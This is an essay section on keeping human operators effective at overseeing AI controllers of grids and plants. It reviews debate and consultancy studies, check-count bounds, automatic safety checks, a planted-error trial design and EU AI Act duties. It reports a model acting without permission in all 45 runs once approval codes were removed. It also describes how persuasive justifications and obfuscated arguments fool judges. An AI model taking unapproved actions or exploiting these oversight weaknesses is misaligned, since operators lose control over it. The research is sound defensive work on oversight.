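The design favoured debate in two ways. First, the judges couldn't see the evidence, so the debaters helped simply by quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks with language models as judges, and debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it did about as well, or only slightly worse, answering the question without a debate. An operator is in between, able to see the plant's displays but not the 250,000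 flows. An opponent that brings up one of those flows gives the operator missing evidence, as the debaters did for the judges by quoting the story.

Second, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A controller in service is wrong much less often, so the gap between 78 and 88 per cent probably overstates what an opponent would add in a control room. Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose its answer, as a controller does. The judge then accepted its wrong choices as readily as its right ones. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also slightly more of the right ones.

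Operators already have opinions about their plant before a second system argues with them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged factual claims about the disease, questioned either two models arguing opposite sides (debate) or one model arguing one side (consultancy), and then judged the claims again. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy.

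In 140 consultancy sessions, the person started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, only 49.3 per cent still gave the right answer. An operator who rightly suspects an action and then reads the controller's fluent justification for it could be talked out of the suspicion just as easily. Among people with mainstream views, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancies, compared with 8.6 per cent of debates.

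Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 online participants for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions were about ten little-known developments in science and technology, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of at most 100 words. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after.

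The result supports debate less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests. The debate group started ten points lower and well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so some of the gain could come from people with wrong beliefs becoming unsure. The two groups' final scores are only nine points apart, and a score of 57.6 per cent is far too low for anyone who approves control actions.

Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate answers from the judges. Among people who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for all debate readers. But only about a quarter of the judgments were made with that much confidence. Combining several people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent, from 45.8 per cent before the debate, whereas letting the judges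 discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Where two operators share a shift, it may be worth having each record a verdict before they talk.

None of these studies used plant or grid operators as judges or a control action as the subject of the dispute. Most of the judges had no expertise in the question. An operator might resist a false argument better, or might be so used to the controller being right that they give the opponent little attention.

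### When another model is the judge

Operators don't have time to hear every dispute, so an engineer could have a third model judge the debates and pass on only the actions it doubts. The evidence for this is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judge from about 85 to 90 per cent. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, though this could be chance. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent for Gemma-3-4B, a small model that a plant could run on its own computers, so a weak judge can do worse after hearing both sides than it did alone.

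Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested the accept-or-refuse form on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution and defended it. An opponent said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem, much as an operator can see the plant's displays.

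With three of the five combinations of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher in debate than in consultancy, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong solutions equally. In debate, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions than in consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. In signal detection terms, they became more sensitive, not merely more inclined to refuse. Of the debate results, this is the closest to what a control room needs, although no people took part.

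The other two combinations showed no benefit. In both, the opponent was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less for themselves once an opponent had spoken. When one of these judges reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the consultancies sampled but only 16 to 31 per cent of the debates. It treated the objection as testimony to summarise. The two problems occurred together, so Elasky and colleagues can't say which mattered more. An engineer can test for both by comparing the opponent's record with the operators' own and watching whether operators look up the number the opponent disputes.

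Most of the benefit came from the opponent's first message. Where debate helped, removing all the later rounds left 94 to 99 per cent of the verdicts unchanged. This is the study's most useful result for an operator who has only seconds to decide.

### Seeing only a few of the numbers

An operator who reads five entries of a fifty-entry vector depends on whoever chose the five. An informal experiment with images isolates this problem, because its systems can't argue and can only choose what a judge sees. Each image is divided into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, sees four of them and has to say what the image depicts. In consultancy, one agent names an answer and picks all four cells to support it. In debate, an opponent picks two of the four to undermine that answer.

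With a judge trained on randomly chosen cells, the consultant became less truthful as it got better at finding persuasive cells. The share of images for which it named the right answer fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of images, while the same share in debate stayed roughly level. At full strength, the debating agent was right 5 to 23 percentage points more often than the consultant.

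Two further results make the opponent look less important. Averaging the judge's opinion over random cells worked almost as well as debate. And when the judge learned from cells that the agents had chosen, the advantage of debate disappeared. On handwritten digits, consultancy reached 94.4 per cent and no version of debate beat it. So the opponent may have helped mainly by keeping a naive judge from being fooled, which training the judge also achieved.

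This suggests that control-room operators should practise on justifications written to make bad actions look good. On a grid, however, random samples are a poor substitute for an opponent. Most parts of an image give some information about what it depicts, but a random sample of five lines from 500 would include a single overloaded line only 1 per cent of the time.

A few checks can also be worse than none. In another informal experiment, two language models debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could ask a third model whether statements agreed with the written description. When the judge asked nothing, the side with the wrong answer won 1.9 per cent of 318 debates. With one question that side won 8.8 per cent, with two 9.4 per cent, and with five 5.3 per cent. It won none with twenty questions, though only 39 debates had that many. A smaller judge also did worse with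 a few questions than with none.

The judge went wrong in two ways. Sometimes the checker rejected an essentially true statement by the honest side because the description didn't confirm one detail. Other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest side and then trusted its whole argument. An operator could easily make the second mistake by looking up line 1, finding the promised 495 megawatts, and concluding that the plan is sound. To prevent this, the display should direct the operator to check the disputed number first.

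### How many checks are enough

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of checks justifies accepting a claim. They borrow from a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier, who can only ask questions and check the answers. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, who may make mistakes.

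Their guarantee depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a check that goes wrong always passes, so a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most

p = 1 − c(1 − q).

After n passed checks of the same kind, the bound is pⁿ. Without needing to know how the model works, the person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once pⁿ falls below a chosen error level, such as 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim then has at most a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, however the model adapts its answers.

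The drawback is that a true claim must also pass every check. If the model always answers adequately, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least cⁿ, which falls as n grows.

Random checking can make n large. Suppose a plan has 100 requirements and the person checks one at random each time. A plan that breaks one requirement passes a correct check 99 per cent of the time, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9 and an error level of 5 per cent, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the person needs more than 300 passed checks. The guaranteed chance of a true claim passing them all would be almost zero. If the person made a mistake only once in 1,000 checks, 299 checks would still be necessary, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a sound plan would be about 74 per cent.

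An opponent could reduce this number sharply by choosing where to look. If it points to a broken limit in at least 90 per cent of bad plans (q = 0.1) and the operator checks correctly 90 per cent of the time, then p is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, and two passed checks bring the bound to 3.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation. Their model has a single prover, so it is closer to consultancy than to debate.

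The calculation also depends on the 90 per cent figure holding for every bad plan, including unusual ones, and on the second search succeeding just as often on flaws that the first one missed. An average from past actions can't establish either condition, and two searches by the same opponent would probably both miss the same flaw.

Even so, designers can use the analysis to test a check by asking whether it could have exposed a flaw if there was one. Asking the model to clarify its reasons may help the operator decide where to look, but it doesn't count as evidence. Zhang and colleagues saw this difference in simulations where one language model questioned another about extremely hard exam questions. With one pair of models, the questioner couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones even after a long exchange. It accepted 32 per cent of the wrong first answers without revision and 25 per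 cent of the right ones.

Their analysis also supports splitting a large check into smaller ones. In a worked example with assumed values for effort and difficulty, a person who checks an entire calculation at once could mistakenly accept a false result 6.2 per cent of the time. Five small random checks with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues have not tested any of this with people, so the value of c is unknown for an operator in the eighth hour of a shift.

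### Disputes an opponent can't settle

Some bad actions have no single decisive flaw. A plan might bring each of forty lines 2 or 3 megawatts closer to its limit without exceeding any limit, yet leave the grid less able to absorb the next fault. If the opponent objects to the effect on any one line, the proposer can correctly reply that the change is small. If the small effects all fall on one line, the opponent can quote their total. Otherwise, engineers have to agree beforehand on a measure that combines them, such as the number of lines above 95 per cent of their limit, so that the dispute is about one number.

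An argument can also be too complicated for a judge to find the error in it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, a proposer might defend higher furnace temperatures with 200 estimates of heat and corrosion, which together imply that the furnace will last as long as before. The opponent knows from similar furnaces that the conclusion is probably wrong, but it can't find the faulty estimate. If one of the 200 is wrong and the operator checks ten at random, the operator has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Elasky and colleagues note that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate in 2025 to reduce this risk, but that work is theoretical.

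Power flows rarely raise this problem, because a simulation gives the result directly and nobody has to follow the argument. Wear, fouling and product quality are harder to simulate, so the proposer may have only a long argument to offer. An operator could reasonably reject any justification that doesn't reduce to a few numbers.

A more serious failure occurs when both sides share an error. If the meter on line 2 reads 288 megawatts but the line actually carries 293, the opponent's alternative would bring the line to 301.75 megawatts, over its limit, while the proposer, opponent and simulator all calculate 296.75. The operator would see an objection raised, checked and resolved, and would probably trust the result more than without an objection. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking a claim against a source doesn't show that the source is right.

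Debate experiments often use two copies of the same model, which are likely to share knowledge gaps. In a plant, the opponent should therefore use evidence that the controller does not, such as a second meter, a power balance at the substation or a separately built simulator. Arguing differently from the same data would not have exposed the faulty meter.

Finally, the operator may not have time for the dispute. A 900-word transcript like those in Khan and colleagues' experiment takes nearly four minutes to read. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes, during which an average grid control room would receive seven or eight alarms. The opponent's two sentences about line 2 take about eight seconds to read, plus the time for the power-flow run. During a shift, probably only a single short objection is practical. Longer debates could fit the evening review of a day-ahead plan.

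Designers also have to decide what happens when time runs out. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the person rejects any claim that hasn't passed enough checks. This is sensible for an answer to a question, but rejecting the controller's action on a grid would leave line 1 at 530 megawatts. Depending on the action, the safer default may be to carry out the controller's plan and keep checking, or to leave the plant as it is. Engineers need to choose the default for each type of action in advance, since neither the proposer nor the opponent has a reason to choose impartially.

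## Testing the arrangement with operators before relying on it

Operators shouldn't have to check what a program can check more reliably. A program can calculate whether line 2 stays below 300 megawatts, and do the same for every other line, before anyone sees the action. It is much less able to notice that a repair is nearly finished, or to decide whether relieving a line is worth cutting off a customer. Operators have to make those judgements, and only a trial with operators can show whether displays, text or an opposing system help them judge better.

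### What a program can check

Several recent systems put a program between a language model and the grid. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a simple one. The language model can propose four kinds of command: change a generator's output, open a line, cut some load (customers' demand), or do nothing. The program then takes each proposal through four steps:

1. Check that the command has the right form and names real equipment.
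2. Apply it to a copy of the grid's present state.
3. Solve a simplified power flow for the copy.
4. Check that the network is still connected, that lines and generators are within their limits, and that the load cut stays within a set budget.

If any check fails, the program blocks the command and sends a list of the broken limits to a person or another controller. On a test network with 14 buses, this usually took less than half a millisecond.

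Rafy tested the program with 500 proposals from a random source, of which 421 were unsafe. Checking only the form of the commands would have released all 421, and a filter for suspicious wording would have released 210. The power-flow check released none. But it used the same grid model that had labelled the actions unsafe, so this shows only that the program applies its own rules correctly, as Rafy points out.

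*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) adds trial execution with rollback. A language model plans several steps and tries them on a copy of the network. Another component then checks for remaining violations and for new ones elsewhere. If the plan has not improved the situation, the system restores the copy to its earlier state and planning starts again. The trial run has to come before the approval because rollback works only on the copy, and nobody can undo a real blackout or an overheated reactor.

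A simulator also helps a language model find a workable action. In *RestoreBench*, Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) gave models 46 cases on each of two networks. In every case, the power-flow calculation had failed to find a solution. On the smaller network, Claude Opus 5 solved 47.8 per cent of the cases when it had to write out all its steps in advance, and 100 per cent when it could test them one at a time. The researchers ran each case only once per model and set-up.

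Software can enforce the approval too. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built a control-room assistant on a digital copy of the Greek transmission network. Any action with side effects needs an approval code that works once, for one user and one exact set of values, so the system can't reuse it for different values. In 1,416 runs with four language models, no such action went ahead without approval. When they removed these controls, a model carried out the action without permission in all 45 runs that required it. The code shows that someone approved the action, but that person may have done so without thinking about it.

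### What the checks miss

An automatic check covers only what its designers put into it. The success test in RestoreBench includes generator limits but deliberately leaves out bus voltages, which Mansutti and colleagues report separately. An operator who saw only "check passed" could easily assume that the voltages were fine. The display should therefore list what the program checked and what it left out.

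The objective may also be wrong. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an assistant whose repairs count as successful if the power flow has a solution and no violations remain. The assistant is allowed to cut load, and since cutting off enough customers will clear almost any overload, a plan that needlessly blacked out a town could count as a success. Grid-Agent's instructions put load cuts last, after switching and batteries, and Rafy's program caps them, but neither rule assesses whether a particular cut is worth making.

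Bad data can make the program accept an unsafe action. Rafy repeated the test with errors in the program's data. When the true loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20 per cent, the program accepted 5.63 per cent of the unsafe actions. When the true line ratings were 20 per cent lower than those in its model, it accepted 30.09 per cent. In the five-generator example, the better plan loads line 2 to 298.5 megawatts, against a limit of 300. If hot weather has lowered the true limit to 290, a check against the old limit will still pass the plan, but an operator who knows about the heat can object.

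No simulation of the plant will reveal facts that nobody entered into the model, such as the quick repair of the fan belt that made a feed cut unnecessary.

Operators can't search every action for problems like these, so designers have to decide when operators should be asked to check one. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists three common arrangements: asking before every action that could have consequences, reviewing the result afterwards, and asking only when a risk signal appears. Reviewing afterwards is reasonable only for actions the plant can reverse. Asking only on a risk signal, such as a thin margin or conflicting readings from two meters, takes the least attention, but an outdated limit sets off no signal. Asking every time is safer for actions that are hard to reverse.

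### Planting wrong actions among right ones

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and finds that inadequate human oversight is a recurring gap in all four. The tests of Grid-Agent, TwinGridShield and RestoreBench used simulated networks and no operators. The trial proposed below is meant to fill that gap at one plant or control room.

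Operators use the simulator they normally train on, with alarms arriving at the usual rate, and accept or refuse a series of proposed actions. About a quarter of the actions are wrong. Beforehand, experienced colleagues who won't take part in the test label every action as right or wrong, working separately and with full knowledge of the simulated plant. The organisers drop any action whose labels differ.

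Most of the wrong actions in the trial should be ones that the automatic checks would pass. Otherwise, it mainly measures how well operators catch errors that the checks would catch anyway.

| Planted error | Example | Evidence available to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| False reading | The meter on line 2 reads 288 MW, but the line carries 293 | The power balance at the substation doesn't close |
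| Outdated limit | The plan takes line 2 to 298.5 MW, but heat has lowered its limit to 290 | A notice in the shift log |
| Fact outside the model | The controller cuts the feed because of a fan that will be running again in ten minutes | A message from the maintenance crew |
| Wrong objective | The plan cuts off a hospital, although moving generation would have been enough | The list of affected customers |
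| Limit missed by a failed check | Line 2 rises to 303 MW, over its limit of 300 | The predicted flow beside the limit |

Every error needs some evidence the operator could find, or a correct refusal would be a lucky guess. Some of the correct actions should look odd, like the substation changes at TenneT that went against operators' habits. Otherwise, people who refuse anything unfamiliar will score too well.

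The trial compares four conditions:

- **Action alone:** the action vector and the ordinary screens.
- **Action with display:** the vector, with bars for the predicted flows, limits and balances.
- **Display with text:** the same bars and a written justification.
- **Display with debate:** the same bars and justification, with an objection from a second system if it has one.

The most important comparison is between "display with text" and "action with display", because it shows whether the words add anything once the operator can see the numbers. The text and the objections must come unedited from the systems that the plant intends to use, and the second system must not be told which actions are wrong. The organisers should also look separately at the wrong actions to which the second system raises no objection, because the lack of an objection might make operators more willing to accept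 them than if there were no second system.

The organisers record the hit rate, the correct rejection rate, the decision time and the operator's reason for each refusal. The reason matters because people also refuse actions by chance. Operators who refuse 20 per cent of the right actions would probably refuse about 20 per cent of the wrong ones without noticing the error. Assessors who don't know the condition should therefore compare each reason with the planted error. If operators refuse 65 of 100 wrong actions but name the planted error in only 40, the other 25 refusals are weak evidence that they can detect errors.

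Operators should write a brief reason whether they accept or refuse an action, because requiring one only for refusals would make accepting easier. The organisers shouldn't tell them after each decision whether they were right, since operators rarely find out in normal work. The organisers should decide in advance what result would justify using the text. For example, they could require the correct rejection rate to rise by 15 percentage points while the hit rate falls by no more than five.

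### How many operators the trial needs

Suppose operators refuse 50 per cent of wrong actions in one condition, and the organisers want to detect a rise to 65 per cent in another. They accept a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. If every decision were independent, the number of wrong actions needed in each condition would be

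n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 166.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 170.

Decisions by the same operator aren't independent, because some people refuse more than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from such differences between people. If each operator judges m wrong actions, the required number grows by a factor of

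1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten wrong actions per operator and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each condition needs 323 wrong actions. That requires 33 operators per condition, or 132 for all four. If the organisers compare three pairs of conditions and tighten the 5 per cent level to allow for this, they need 43 operators per condition. With 23 people in each group, as in the formaldehyde-plant experiment, a trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 17 points.

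Giving each operator more wrong actions to judge only partly makes up for having fewer operators. Each condition still needs 25 operators if each judges 20 wrong actions instead of ten, and at least 17 however many they judge.

Few control rooms could spare 132 operators. It is more practical for every operator to work in all four conditions, so that differences between people largely cancel out. With ten wrong actions in each condition, about 16 operators would then be enough if each condition helps them all by a similar amount. Each operator would judge 160 actions, which takes more than five hours at two minutes per action. Operators who have read objections about line 2 will look out for line 2 afterwards, so the order of the conditions has to vary between operators, and each condition needs its own set of actions.

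Neither design gives precise results for individual kinds of error. With five kinds and ten wrong actions per operator, 33 operators judge only 66 examples of each kind in a condition. That is enough to detect only differences of about 24 points or more, so the trial could show that text helps overall without showing whether it helps with one kind of error, such as false readings.

### When errors are rare

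A quarter of the actions in the trial are wrong, but in service it might be one in a hundred or fewer. When errors are that rare, operators will probably catch a smaller share of them. Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' study refused less of the wrong advice when it came from the more reliable adviser.

Monotony is one reason to test the arrangement with operators first. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through the answers one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses and for borderline cases. The study consisted of four small workshops and didn't measure vigilance over a shift, but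 an operator who approves a hundred sound actions in a row may well feel the same frustration.

The correct rejection rate can also fall when operators are as attentive as ever. Suppose they refuse 65 per cent of the wrong actions and 20 per cent of the right ones in the trial. At the same rates in service, with 10 wrong actions in every 1,000, they would refuse six or seven wrong actions and 198 right ones. About 97 per cent of their refusals would be mistakes, and plant managers would soon want fewer of them. If the operators then became readier to accept actions, and refused only 2 per cent of the right ones, they would refuse only about 20 per cent of the wrong ones, assuming their sensitivity (the d′ of signal detection theory) hadn't changed.

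The trial's 65 per cent is therefore best read as a measure of how well operators can perform when they expect errors. Repeating the trial at a realistic error rate is impractical. If one action in a hundred were wrong, each operator would have to judge about 1,000 actions to see ten wrong ones, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes per action.

A simpler test is to include one unannounced wrong action in an ordinary training session. If 33 operators each see one and 20 refuse it, the true refusal rate probably lies between 44 and 75 per cent. That estimate is too rough to compare text with debate, but the test would reveal a drop to 20 per cent.

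### What EU law asks

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mylonas and colleagues note, these include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. It isn't always obvious whether a controller is a safety component, but one that prevents overloads is more likely to count than one that only saves fuel. Chemical plants are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure, though AI built into some of their equipment could fall under the rules for regulated products.

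Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

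These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, which include critical infrastructure, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

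The Act sets no minimum correct rejection rate. A company might try to meet the provision on automation bias with an on-screen warning and an hour of training, but its operators could understand the bias and still accept most wrong actions. A planted-error trial would give far better evidence that the oversight works.

Faas and colleagues cite a more demanding standard, proposed by Sterz and colleagues. Under it, oversight is effective only if the person has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for instance), and is motivated to do the job properly. Article 14 deals mainly with power and knowledge. Exhaustion and lost motivation are more likely to appear after months of service than in a trial, so the plant has to keep watching for them.

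### Signs that approval has become a formality

Much of the evidence is already in the plant's logs. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, looked for measures of behaviour that a plant could collect without fitting operators with sensors. From the simulator records of the formaldehyde-plant experiment, they extracted reaction times, the procedures and mimics that participants opened, and the alarms that participants silenced or acknowledged. They note that real plants record manual interventions but rarely analyse them. For approvals, engineers could look for the following signs:

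- **Approvals come faster than anyone could read.** A 60-word justification takes about 15 seconds, so an operator who approves after four hasn't read it.
- **Hard cases take no longer than easy ones.** Operators should spend more time on an action that leaves a line at 99 per cent of its limit than on one that leaves it at 70.
- **Nobody opens the evidence.** The operator approves without looking at the linked readings, even when two meters disagree.
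- **Approvals arrive in batches**, for example at the end of a shift.
- **Refusals stop, or always give the same reason.**

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. An experienced operator may recognise a familiar action at a glance, so engineers should compare each operator's times with that operator's times in the trial. A high approval rate is not a sign of trouble in itself, because a perfect operator would approve 99 per cent of the actions of a controller that is right 99 per cent of the time. But if 1 per cent of actions are wrong and operators catch 65 per cent of those, the chance of 1,000 approvals in a row is only about 0.15 per cent.

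Engineers can estimate how many wrong actions get through by taking a random sample of approved actions each month and judging them again with information that arrived later, such as corrected meter readings and maintenance reports. This is slow when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of approved actions are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37 per cent chance of containing no wrong actions.

Planting wrong proposals in live service shows sooner whether operators catch them. The software must make it impossible for such a proposal to reach the equipment, and as soon as the operator decides, it must cancel the proposal and tell the operator it was a test. Operators should know that these tests happen, but not when, and the software should suspend them whenever the plant is under stress. The tests also give operators a reason to keep checking, since errors are no longer so rare. However, someone may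 mistake a real emergency for a test.

If operators accept most of the planted errors, the plant should stop counting their approval as a safeguard. It could ask for approval less often, so that operators have time to examine the actions that matter. In the meantime, it could restrict the controller to reversible actions that the automatic checks cover well.
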